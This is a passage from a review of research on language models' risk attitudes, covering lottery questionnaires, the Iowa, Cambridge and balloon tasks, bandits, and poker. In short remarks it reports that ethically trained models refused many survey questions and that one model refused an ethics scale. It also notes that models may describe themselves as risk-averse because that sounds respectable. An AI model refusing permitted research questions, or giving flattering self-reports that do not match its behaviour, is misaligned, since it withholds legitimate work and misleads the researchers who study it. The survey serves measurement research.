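| Helpful | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
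| All three | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

All four trained copies called themselves risk-averse in 100 out of 100 answers. The copy with all three kinds of training was also more cautious on every other question. But the helpful copy rated itself more willing to take risks than before and put more money into the stock fund. The honest copy also put in slightly more.

Ouyang and colleagues then told each copy that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. The original Mistral invested $8.76 as a risk-loving agent and $1.78 as a risk-averse one. The copy with all three kinds of training invested nothing under any instruction. The honest copy rated itself 9.87 as a risk-loving agent and 3.12 as a risk-averse one, but it invested about the same amount ($4.01 and $4.33) and picked lottery B every time. A persona prompt can therefore change how a model describes itself without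 changing its choices between gambles.

Ouyang and colleagues pool the five models and estimate that a 10% rise in the ethics score lowers risk-taking by 2% to 8%. With only five models, this estimate depends heavily on Mistral, whose ethics score rose by far the most. GPT-4o already answered over 90% of the ethics questions correctly and barely changed.

The ethics training may also have changed Mistral in other ways, since its accuracy at judging the sentiment of a text fell from 70% to 17%. A comparison with the same amount of training on unrelated exchanges would show how much of the caution comes from the ethical content. Mistral's attitude to risk before the training is also uncertain, because its most common answer to the attitude question was "risk-neutral" in one published table and "risk-loving" in another.

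### Predicting how people would choose

A model can also answer lottery questions on someone else's behalf. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing, each of whom had made nine or ten choices between lotteries. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and had the models choose between the same lotteries in the role of that person. They ran every choice three times, kept the majority answer, and estimated γ for the people and for their simulated counterparts.

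| City | People | GPT-4o's predictions | o1-mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would be more cautious than they were in all four cities. In Sydney, one lottery offered an even chance of 0.5 or 20. Someone with the real respondents' γ would value it the same as a certain payment of 7.33, but someone with the γ from GPT-4o's predictions would value it at only 1.72. The abstract reports that both models were more risk-averse than the people, but in Hong Kong o1-mini's predictions were less risk-averse than the real respondents.

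These figures measure a model's beliefs about other people, or at least its ability to imitate them, not what it would choose for itself. A γ of 1.39 would fit GPT-4o poorly, since it describes itself as risk-neutral and invests a third of its $10 in a long shot. The models were also prompted to compare expected values and weigh the risks, which may have influenced their choices.

### One gamble or several

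Many people refuse a favourable gamble if they can play it only once, but accept it if they can play it several times. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning 2,000 yuan or losing 500. Someone who plays once has a 50% chance of losing money. Over five plays, that chance falls to about 3%, because they lose money overall only if they lose all five bets.

In *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this gamble and eight others. Their table lists the same probability for the gain and the loss in each gamble. This looks like a misprint, because if the loss has the remaining probability, each gamble has an expected value of about 750 yuan.

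Both models accepted more often when the gamble was repeated. The regression results imply that GPT-3.5 accepted 87% of single gambles and 92% of repeated ones, while GPT-4 accepted 74% and 87%. The models' answers therefore depended on how risk adds up over several plays, which a general self-rating can't measure. But a prompt that describes a series of gambles is still a single question, so the model commits in advance without seeing a loss or deciding whether to continue, which is when people fail to follow their plans.

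### How far to trust the answers

Some models may choose an option by its position in the list, regardless of its content. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the options of the attitude question and dropped several small models that always repeated the last one. The six lotteries run from safest to riskiest, so a model that favours one letter would appear to have an attitude to risk. Gemma 7B called itself risk-averse in 89% of its answers but always picked F, the last and riskiest lottery. ChatGLM 6B mostly called itself risk-neutral but always picked A, the safest.

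A question's wording can determine whether a model answers at all. In the 2024 version, the attitude question asked for the model's view "as an investor but not a language model Assistant" because this reduced refusals, so the models answered in an assigned role. Each additional refusal out of 180 went with about 1.2 cents less invested out of $10, so leaving refusals out may make the models look bolder than they are. Ethical training made refusals more common. Even after Ouyang and colleagues raised the number of repetitions to 500, about 15% of the ethically trained models' answers to the $10 investment question were missing.

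The language of the prompt also affects the answers, at least when a model predicts people's choices. When Song and colleagues translated their prompt into Chinese, the γ from GPT-4o's predictions for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95, even further from the real respondents' 0.13. Technical details that users rarely see, such as compression, may also change a model's answers. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, 4% of Llama 2 7B's answers described the model as risk-loving, compared with 94% for a copy compressed to use less memory.

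Models may also give the answer that sounds best. People do this too, but developers also train models directly on which answers are acceptable. This training probably explains the near-minimum ethics scores on DOSPERT, since the ethics items describe acts, such as shoplifting, that are wrong as well as risky. When Zeng and colleagues tried a longer scale of 106 ethical violations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to complete it. Models may likewise call themselves "risk-averse" because it sounds respectable for an assistant, and none of these instruments can distinguish that from an accurate self-description.

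Repeating a prompt does not solve any of these problems. A hundred answers to one prompt average out sampling randomness, but any error caused by the prompt's wording recurs each time. RakutenAI 7B gave the same answers to all five questions in every run, so the 99 runs after the first added nothing new.

When Frey and colleagues retested people after six months, a similar score was evidence of a lasting trait because the respondents had lived through half a year since the first test. A model does not change between two runs of the same prompt, so a repeated answer is weaker evidence of such a trait. Better evidence would be an answer that stays the same when the wording, the order of the options and the language change, and that agrees with the model's answers to other questions about risk. In July 2026, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*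 (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still described it as unclear whether models combine lasting risk preferences with adjustments to context, as people do. Finding out whether any of these answers predict how a model will bet requires comparing them with its play.

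## Do models choose differently when they must learn the odds?

A described gamble gives a model every outcome and probability, so the model can work out which option pays more on average. In many settings, though, an agent has to learn the odds from results. It must decide what to try, keep track of what happened and then choose. Its choice may differ from the one it would make if it knew the odds.

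Suppose one button always pays $5, and another pays $20 half the time and nothing otherwise. A model that keeps pressing the first button may have tried the second twice, won nothing, and concluded that it pays badly. It may never have tried the second button. Or it may know roughly what both pay and prefer the certain $5. The model keeps pressing the first button in all three cases, but only the last is risk aversion. The first is a wrong estimate of the odds, and the second is too little exploration.

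### The gap in people

Psychologists call the human version of this difference the description–experience gap. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported it in 2004, after comparing people who read the odds of a gamble with people who sampled its outcomes before choosing. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled gave rare outcomes too little weight.

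Small samples explain part of the gap. Someone who draws five times from an option that pays off one time in ten has a 59% chance of never seeing the payoff. That person may choose differently from someone who read the odds, even if both like risk equally, because the sample was misleading.

### Stated odds and written histories

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) looked for a similar gap in 20 language models and gave the same choices to 360 people in the United States. One prompt format stated the odds, and the other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The models did not sample the options themselves, so the researchers call the difference in choices between the formats a description–history gap. In both formats the model chose once, with no balance at stake, so the answers are stated preferences.

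| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared as a choice between losses. The options were shown in both orders and with three different instructions about explaining the choice, which made 324 questions in total. Each model answered every question ten times. For each question, Ge and colleagues calculated how often a model picked a given option, then correlated these shares with those of other models, the human participants, and an imaginary risk-neutral agent.

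The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, agreed closely with the risk-neutral agent, with correlations between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku.

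A low correlation with the risk-neutral agent may reflect risk aversion rather than mistakes. An agent with constant relative risk aversion and no other money prefers the 96 in the first pair if its γ is above about 0.27, and the certain 3,500 in the second if its γ is above about 0.37. A moderately cautious agent would therefore disagree with the risk-neutral one on two of the three choices between gains.

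To separate caution from inconsistency, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory with four parameters. One describes how value grows with the payoff and another how the agent weighs probabilities. The other two, both written β, describe how reliably the agent picks the option it values more, one for gains and one for losses. The probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

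With the largest payoff scaled to 1, the options in the second pair are worth 0.8 and 0.7 to a risk-neutral agent. This agent takes the better option practically always if β is 181, 75% of the time if β is 11, and about two-thirds of the time if β is 7. The fit restricted β to values between 0.01 (nearly random choice) and 1,000.

| Who chose | β with stated odds (gains, losses) | β with histories (gains, losses) |
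|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1,000, 802 | 460, 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 832, 711 | 1,000, 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 815, 857 | 147, 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 221, 244 | 4.8, 23 |
| DeepSeek Chat (conversational) | 181, 149 | 11, 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (conversational) | 27, 42 | 2.6, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 205, 0.01 | 0.01, 39 |
| People | 96, 0.01 | 7, 7 |

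Histories had little effect on the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and a larger effect on those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They made the conversational models far less consistent, except in GPT-4.1's choices between losses. This loss of consistency is different from a change in attitude to risk. The parameter for how value grows with the payoff rose from 0.79 to 1.53 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.93 to 1.57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would mean a move from mild risk aversion to risk-seeking for gains. But it hardly changed for DeepSeek Chat, and the fitted equations predicted the conversational models' choices from histories poorly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58.

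Three pairs of gambles are also too few to estimate an attitude to risk precisely. If a model always makes the same three choices, many combinations of parameters fit them equally well. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, the 95% interval for the value parameter runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the published estimate of 0.87.

With histories, people's choices moved closer to those of the risk-neutral agent, whereas every leading model's choices moved further away. The human estimates are rough (the interval for the 96 in the table runs from 7 to 379), but the results do not support the idea that models have the same description–experience gap as people.

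### What a short history can tell a careful reader

Histories can change a model's choice even if it makes no mistakes, because a sample may favour the wrong option. If the two lists are independent and contain 20 payoffs each, a model that calculates both averages correctly and picks the higher one will choose the option with the lower expected value about 46% of the time in the first pair, 9% in the second and 41% in the third.

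However, sampling luck cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of model, since both received the same lists. When the leading reasoning models chose from histories, the fitted equations still predicted their choices, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that these models counted the payoffs accurately. The conversational models probably miscounted or answered without counting. They were also much more likely to change their answer when the two options swapped places.

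The leading conversational models chose more like the risk-neutral agent when they saw 100 payoffs than when they saw 20, even though a longer list is harder to count. The longer list filled only a small part of the text these models can read at once, so a lack of room probably doesn't explain why their choices differed from the risk-neutral agent's.

Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same families and suggest that training in mathematical reasoning makes the difference. With stated odds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a β of 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses, while its mathematical version had 1,000 and 403. With histories, the mathematical version's β fell to 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses, while the larger Qwen3-30B-Thinking still had 668 and 585. Mathematical training therefore helped a small model compare gambles with stated odds, but did not make it good at working out the odds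 from a history.

Most models agreed more with the risk-neutral agent when they had to explain their choice in one sentence. Asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of this increase, especially in conversational models. Asking a model to justify its choice may therefore change the preference a study is meant to measure.

### The Iowa gambling task

In the Iowa gambling task, a player repeatedly draws cards from four decks without knowing what each deck pays. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced it in 1994 to study patients with damage to the front of the brain. Every card brings a reward, and some also bring a penalty. The payoffs below illustrate the design.

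| Deck | Reward per card | Penalty | Chance of penalty | Expected value per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $250 | 0.5 | 100 − 0.5 × 250 = −$25 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 | 0.1 | 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −$25 |
| C | $50 | $50 | 0.5 | 50 − 0.5 × 50 = +$25 |
| D | $50 | $250 | 0.1 | 50 − 0.1 × 250 = +$25 |

Decks A and B look better at first because their rewards are twice as large as those in C and D. Deck B is especially misleading, since a player has a 35% chance of drawing ten cards from it without a penalty and earning $1,000. Successful players move to C and D once they have seen enough penalties.

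*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) summarises the findings of the original studies. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, kept their intellectual abilities and understood which decks were bad, but did not avoid them. Healthy people began making good choices before they could explain why. Damasio argues that people normally get an emotional warning before a bad choice, and that these patients lack it.

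The patients show that people, too, can describe a risk accurately and still choose badly. If a patient can say that deck B loses money and still draw from it, a language model's correct description of a risk is weak evidence of what the model will choose. Healthy people can also choose well before they can describe the odds, so a player's failure to describe them does not prove that the player has learned nothing.

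Glover also looked for a parallel in Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, by giving it a single choice between a red path and a blue path. The model strongly preferred blue. After it read that earlier travellers came to harm on the blue path, it chose red only 52% of the time. Adding an emotion-related signal to its internal state raised this to 80%. Each figure is based on 40 answers, and about half the outputs at this signal strength turned into unrelated stories. The task also had no decks, draws or running score, so the result does not show how a model plays the Iowa task.

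### Models and people at the same decks

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models and 120 people, mostly students, play the Iowa task with the same instructions. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each game lasted 80 rounds, and the choices counted towards a score, so they are evidence of enacted preferences.

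All five models scored higher than people on the share of cards drawn from good decks minus the share drawn from bad ones. Claude had the highest median score. The models' share of good choices also rose faster than people's over the game, and all of them except GPT-4o came close to two standard computer strategies for this kind of problem.

The models had one advantage over people in this comparison, because the prompt listed their earlier choices and outcomes before every new choice. People saw the result of each round and their total score, but had to remember the rest. Having a written record may explain some of the models' faster learning.

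Li and colleagues then fitted a learning model to the choices. In its usual form, each deck has a running value E, and every outcome x counts as x^α if it is a gain and −λ × |x|^α if it is a loss. After each round, the values change as follows:

new E = A × old E + value of the outcome, for the chosen deck;

new E = A × old E, for the other decks.

The player is more likely to choose decks with a higher value E, and the parameter c controls how strongly E affects the choice. A high A means that old outcomes fade slowly, a high α means that large payoffs count for more, and a λ above 1 means that losses count for more than equal gains. All five models had higher A, α and c than people, so they relied more on older outcomes, gave more weight to large payoffs, and chose the highest-value deck more reliably. All except GPT-4o also had a higher λ, so they reacted more strongly to losses.

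The models could have earned their high scores by learning the averages or merely by avoiding penalties. In the illustration above, deck C has both a higher average and a narrower spread than either bad deck, so a model that strongly avoids large losses would choose it even without a good estimate of the odds. Risk preference is easier to see in the choice between C and D, which have the same average. In the illustration, D has the wider spread, so a risk-averse player who knew the payoffs would choose C and a risk-seeking one would choose D.

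In the last ten rounds, people drew from C and D about equally often. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured D, which has rarer but larger penalties than C. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured C. At face value, this would make the first three models risk-seeking and the other two risk-averse.

### The same models when they know the odds

Li and colleagues also had the five models play the Cambridge gambling task, which provides a check on this interpretation. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bets on the colour of the box that hides a coin. The bet can be 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current score, and the player wins or loses that amount. The proportion of red and blue boxes gives the exact odds, so the player doesn't have to learn them.

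All five models almost always bet on the more common colour, but the size of their bets differed widely. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their score whatever the odds. Claude bet more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50%, and Gemini usually less than 30%. People bet about 25% when the split was six to four, and much more as the odds improved.

For most of the models, this contradicts the interpretation of the Iowa choices. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the deck that a cautious player would pick but made the largest bets, while GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the deck that a bold player would pick but made the smallest. Only Claude looked bold in both its deck choices and its bets. The models may be reacting to how often a deck produces a loss, as Li and colleagues suggest, or early luck with one deck may have misled a model about what it pays. Either way, choices between decks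 that a player has had to learn about are a poor measure of its attitude to risk.

In the Cambridge task, a risk-neutral player would bet the maximum of 95% on the more common colour every time. Li and colleagues describe o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as strongly risk-seeking, but their bets of around 90% may come from maximising the expected score.

Bets that stay at a middle level are harder to explain. If a player always stakes 60%, the formula for even-money bets gives a γ of about 0.29 when the split is six to four and 1.58 when it is nine to one. No single γ fits both, so a model that bets this way is not applying constant relative risk aversion across different odds. In people, failing to adjust bets to the odds can be a sign of a psychiatric condition, but a model that always bets the same share may just be following a simple rule.

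Asking GPT-4o to play a role, such as a risk-taking or risk-averse one, made little difference to its choices. Li and colleagues repeated the tasks with changes to the role, temperature, scores and setting, and report that the overall patterns stayed the same. They ran each version only ten times, so they could have missed a small effect.

### Bandits and exploration

The Iowa task is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the result of the option it picks. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, and researchers call the options arms. The agent has to balance exploitation (choosing what has worked best so far) against exploration (trying something else to learn about it).

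A standard solution is the upper confidence bound rule (UCB). It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average payoff and picks the arm with the highest total. In a common version, the total is

average payoff + √(2 × ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds played and n is how often the agent has tried that arm. Suppose that after 20 rounds one arm has paid 0.5 on average over 12 tries, and another 0.3 over two tries. Their totals are 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21 and 0.3 + 1.73 = 2.03, so the rule picks the second arm. An arm with no tries always comes first.

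Exploration can look like risk-seeking, because the agent gives up a familiar payoff for an unknown one. But exploring also gives the agent information, which is more useful when many rounds remain. A risk-averse agent may therefore explore early in a long game, and a risk-seeking agent has less to gain from exploring just before the end.

In one task from *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), the player first sees four payoffs from two slot machines and then makes either one choice or six. A player with six choices has a reason to try the less familiar machine first. The main comparison covered seven well-known models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Almost all of them earned more than people, but most explored far less. They did well because choosing the machine with the better record often works in such a short game.

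### When a model's reasoning is right and its move is wrong

Exploring too little does more harm when there are more buttons to choose from. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on games with up to 20 buttons and 50 rounds. With ten buttons and written reasoning before each move, the smallest version (2B) tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones (9B and 27B) tried 65%. Without the reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models hardly tried anything new after the first ten rounds and mostly stayed with the best button they had found.

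The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the history, even if that button paid badly. It picked the most frequent button 96% of the time in this test, compared with 14% for the 27B model. The small model was copying a pattern in the text, so these choices are not evidence of its risk preference.

Schmied and colleagues then compared the 27B model's reasoning with its moves. In every round, they had it write out the UCB rule, calculate the value of each button, and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button with the highest value in the model's calculation was the one with the highest true value. It was correct 87% of the time. But after correct reasoning, the model pressed the right button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it made the "greedy" choice, meaning the button with the highest value among those it had already tried.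 (The paper's introduction puts this share at 64%.)

Researchers call this a knowing–doing gap. Under the study's definitions, the greedy button differs from the right one only when the right one is untried. In the most common failure, therefore, the model worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed a familiar one. This resembles the behavior of patients in the Iowa task, but the instructions told the model which rule to use, so the result is about whether it carried out a procedure, not whether it acted on a preference it had stated.

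A further experiment suggests that exploration was the main weakness. When the program first had the agent try every button once, the 27B model performed almost as well as UCB. Lack of information was therefore a bigger problem for this model than wrong estimates of the odds.

### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, which makes moves and reasoning that lead to higher rewards more likely. Both models had lower regret afterwards, where regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best button. The 2B model also tried more buttons, with coverage up by 12% after 30,000 training steps. Coverage fell at first, so a shorter experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion.

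The small model also became less likely to copy frequent moves. When the history contained at most ten repetitions of a button, the share of moves that copied it fell from 70% to 35%. The model still tended to copy the button when there were many repetitions.

Giving the model an extra point during training for each new button it tried had a larger effect, raising coverage from 50% to 70%. Training on 32,000 games played by UCB worked better still and brought the 2B model's regret close to UCB's. So a model's reluctance to explore depends a good deal on the behavior developers reward or demonstrate in training.

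Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing–doing gap. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the 27B model but trained the two smaller ones. The trained models explored better and earned higher rewards, but these results do not show how often a trained model acts on its own correct reasoning.

### The balloon task

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task measures risk-taking under unknown odds more directly. A player pumps up an imaginary balloon and earns money for each pump, but loses it all if the balloon bursts before they cash out. Suppose each pump adds $1 and the balloon is equally likely to burst on any of ten pumps. A player who plans to stop after n pumps then earns n × (1 − n/10) dollars on average. If the odds were known, a risk-neutral player would plan to stop after five pumps, which earns $2.50 on average, and a risk-averse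 player would stop earlier.

Coda-Forno and colleagues included the balloon task in their 2024 tests of 35 models, all now old. All seven models in the main comparison did badly on it, taking either no risk or as much as possible. Llama 2 70B and its chat version used opposite strategies but earned the same score, so the difference can't be seen from the score alone. Similarly, in the example above, a player who never pumps and one who never stops both earn nothing.

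These results are weak evidence of an attitude to risk. A sensible player who dislikes risk would still pump a few times, and one who likes risk would still stop before the balloon was certain to burst. All-or-nothing play suggests that the models did not estimate the odds or did not use them. The experiments were also run at a temperature of zero, which may have made the behaviour more uniform.

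Across all 35 models, closed models took more risk than open ones, even though developers often give closed models hidden instructions that might be expected to make them careful. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that researchers have validated these tasks for people but not yet for language models. The study that introduced the balloon task found that people's behaviour in it correlates with how they describe themselves, but CogBench has no risk questionnaire that would allow the same check for models.

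Not all of the more recent models in the Cambridge task played in this extreme way. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini bet intermediate amounts, but they were given the odds, so their results do not show that newer models would do better with the balloon.

### How to separate the causes

An experiment could separate bad estimates, too little exploration and attitude to risk by offering the same gambles in three formats. If the prompt states the odds, a model's choice depends mainly on its attitude to risk and its ability to calculate. If the prompt instead gives a history of past outcomes, the model must also estimate the odds. If the model has to collect that history itself, its choices also depend on how much it explores. A model that is cautious only in the last format is probably exploring too little, while one that is cautious in all three is more likely to be risk-averse.

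The studies so far cover parts of this design. Ge and colleagues compared telling models the odds with showing them past outcomes, and found a large difference for conversational models that seems to come mostly from poor estimation. Schmied and colleagues compared models playing freely with models playing after every button had been tried, and found that the models explored too little. Li and colleagues tested the same five models with known and unknown odds, but in games that differ in many other ways.

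A researcher can also ask a model to estimate the odds before each move. If the estimate is wrong but the move fits it, the model's attitude to risk may not have changed. Asking may affect the move, though, because Ge and colleagues found that asking a model to explain its choice can change that choice. It is safer to run some games with the question and some without it.

### Do models recognise the tasks?

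The Iowa task and the classic gambles appear in many psychology papers and textbooks, so they are probably in models' training data. A model could pick decks C and D in the Iowa task because its training data identified them as the good ones. For a famous gamble, it could repeat the textbook answer, which may be either the rational choice or the one people usually make.

The researchers took some precautions. Li and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed the payoffs, and varied the order of the options. Coda-Forno and colleagues generated most of their problems by computer, so the exact numbers are unlikely to appear in training data. Ge and colleagues used gambles similar but not identical to the classic ones.

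Some of the tasks are only lightly disguised. The first pair used by Ge and colleagues, 100 with probability 0.33 or 96 with probability 0.34, comes from a well-known choice in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, with the payoffs divided by 25. In their Iowa task, Li and colleagues still called the good decks C and D. Changing the payoffs and the order of the options does not hide the good decks from a model that remembers their letters.

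Some of the results are hard to explain by memory alone. The models in the Iowa task improved during the game, whereas a model that had memorized the answer could have chosen C and D from the first round. The models also differed in which of the two good decks they preferred. In the study by Ge and colleagues, the conversational models often changed their choice when the options swapped places, which a memorized answer to the gamble would not explain.

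None of this rules out partial recognition of the task, which could help a model learn faster even if it doesn't immediately know the best decks. Researchers could test this directly by moving the good payoffs to decks A and B, or by making the decks with the largest rewards the best ones in the long run. After either change, a model that relies on what it has read would start with the wrong decks and take longer to switch than one that learns from its results.

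## Is a model's risk-taking consistent across investing, poker and other tasks?

A model's statements about risk can predict its behaviour only if that behaviour is fairly consistent. If a model bets 10% of its balance on one run of a game and 90% on the next, no questionnaire answer will predict its bets. Under the usual assumptions about measurement error, the expected correlation between two measures cannot exceed √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their retest correlations (how well each measure correlates with a repetition of itself). Frey and colleagues found retest correlations in people of 0.68 for questionnaires and 0.46 for behavioural tasks, which give a maximum of about 0.56.

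A model's stated plan for one game can predict its behavior as long as the model plays that game consistently. The claim "I am risk-averse" requires consistency across tasks, because a model with that trait should be relatively cautious when it invests, plays cards or steers a vehicle.

### Separating perceived danger from the decision

An agent that flies a drone straight through strong wind may like risk, or it may not have noticed the wind. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations by having each agent rate the danger from 0 to 100 as well as act. They tested six models and 100 people on three tasks.

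| Task | What the agent rates | What it decides | Bolder choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone past walls in hidden wind | Danger of the environment, after the flight | One move at a time | More moves towards the goal while the wind blows |
| Assess an emergency patient | The patient's risk | An urgency level from 1 to 5 | A less urgent level |
| Divide money among three assets | Market risk | The share in each asset | More in the most volatile asset |

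Only the drone task clearly measures enacted preferences, because each move uses battery and changes the drone's position. In the patient task, the model sees several updates but makes one final decision. The portfolio prompt lists 60 past price changes for each asset but no balance or earlier results, so the model's answer is closer to a choice between described gambles.

Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5). They then estimated how the chance of each category depends on the danger rating, using the equation

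log [P(category ≤ k) / P(category > k)] = θₖ − βx,

where x is the rating divided by 100. The slope β describes how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger. The thresholds θₖ determine how bold the agent is at any given rating. As a single measure of risk attitude, the researchers took the average expected category over all ratings from 0 to 100. An agent whose expected category falls in a straight line from 4.5 at no danger to 1.5 at maximum danger would score 3.

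### Consistency within and between the three tasks

Sun and colleagues first repeated three fixed conditions of each task 30 times, with no memory between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly consistent. Its danger ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2% of their mean, averaged over the tasks, and it chose the same category 99.7% of the time when its ratings were similar. Grok 4's decisions were the least consistent. When its ratings were similar, it chose the same category 80.3% of the time overall and 66% of the time in the patient task. Qwen3-Max's ratings of the same drone conditions varied by 51.6% of their mean, but it made the same decision whenever its ratings were similar.

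These repetitions mostly measure how random a model's output is. Comparing tasks is a stronger test of whether a model has a general attitude to risk. Five models ranked in the same order in all three tasks, from most cautious to boldest: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was the most cautious of the six in the patient and portfolio tasks but the boldest in the drone task.

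The paper reports perfect agreement among the tasks (Kendall's W = 1.00, p = 0.017), but only after leaving out Grok 4. With all six models, the published ranks give a W of 0.62 and a p-value of about 0.10. The other five models' agreement is still unlikely to be luck. If the ranks were random, the chance that dropping any one model would leave a perfect match across three tasks is at most 1 in 2,400. But Grok 4 was the most cautious model with patients and portfolios and the least cautious with drones, so a buyer who had tested it only on the first two tasks would have been wrong about the third.

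Models could also rank in the same order across tasks because of how they use the rating scale. Suppose two models make the same moves in the same wind, but one habitually rates the danger 40 and the other 70. The second model appears bolder at every rating, because it does at 70 what the first does at 40. If each model keeps its rating habit in every task, the ranking will agree across tasks even when the models are equally willing to take risks. Comparing their decisions in identical conditions, without the ratings, would test this explanation.

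The tasks also have problems. Judging a patient's risk is nearly the same as judging the patient's urgency, so a model's two answers should agree whatever its attitude to risk. In the drone task, the index of caution compares moves up or down with moves to the right while the wind blows. The wind pushes the drone left or right, so moving up or down does not correct for it and probably has more to do with getting around walls. This may partly explain Grok 4's reversal.

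The slopes were less stable across tasks than the overall scores. A model that adjusted its decisions sharply to perceived danger in one task did not necessarily do so in another. So a general statement such as "I am cautious" may not predict how a model responds when a situation becomes more dangerous, even if it predicts the model's average boldness.

People's scores ranged widely, from cautious to bold, while the models' scores fell within a narrow band. Sun and colleagues think this is because training on human feedback pulls models towards an average attitude. They did not compare the models with versions that lacked this training, and six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people even if the training had no effect.

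### Joining and raising in poker

Poker gives a model more ways to take risks. In Texas Hold'em, each player receives two private cards and can bet before any shared cards appear. Two players must make bets called blinds, and the others can fold without losing chips, match the larger blind, or raise. Rong and colleagues measured how often six models from 2026 voluntarily put in chips at this stage (participation) and how often they raised (which the researchers call proactiveness). Both measures reflect enacted preferences, since every bet changes the number of chips a player holds.

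At first, the same model played all six seats at a poker table. Each player had 1,000 chips, the blinds were 5 and 10, and each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro joined between 18% and 23% of hands and raised in 6% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro joined more hands. GPT-5.4 joined about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Play differed more between models than between sessions of the same model.

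Most of these differences remained when the six models played each other instead. Four models showed no significant change on either measure. GPT-5.4 joined and raised more than before, while Gemini did both less. These two were already at the extremes, so they moved further apart, and the six models showed no sign of converging on a common style.

A model's participation and raising rates in poker reflect its skill and its beliefs about opponents as well as its attitude to risk. A player who can tell that a hand is strong should bet on it, and a raise can end a hand before much is at stake. In one published hand, Claude raised to 35 chips with a king and a jack, and everyone else folded. GPT-5.4 won more hands than any other model at the mixed tables (31%, compared with Gemini's 8%), but these shares don't account for how much each model lost in the other hands.

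### How poker players respond to higher costs

Rong and colleagues also raised the larger blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200 while keeping the starting stack at 1,000. Matching it once costs 1% of the stack at the lowest level and 20% at the highest. They fitted a straight line to each model's rates over the four levels:

| Model | Change in participation per level (percentage points) | Change in raising per level (percentage points) |
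|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.26 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 |

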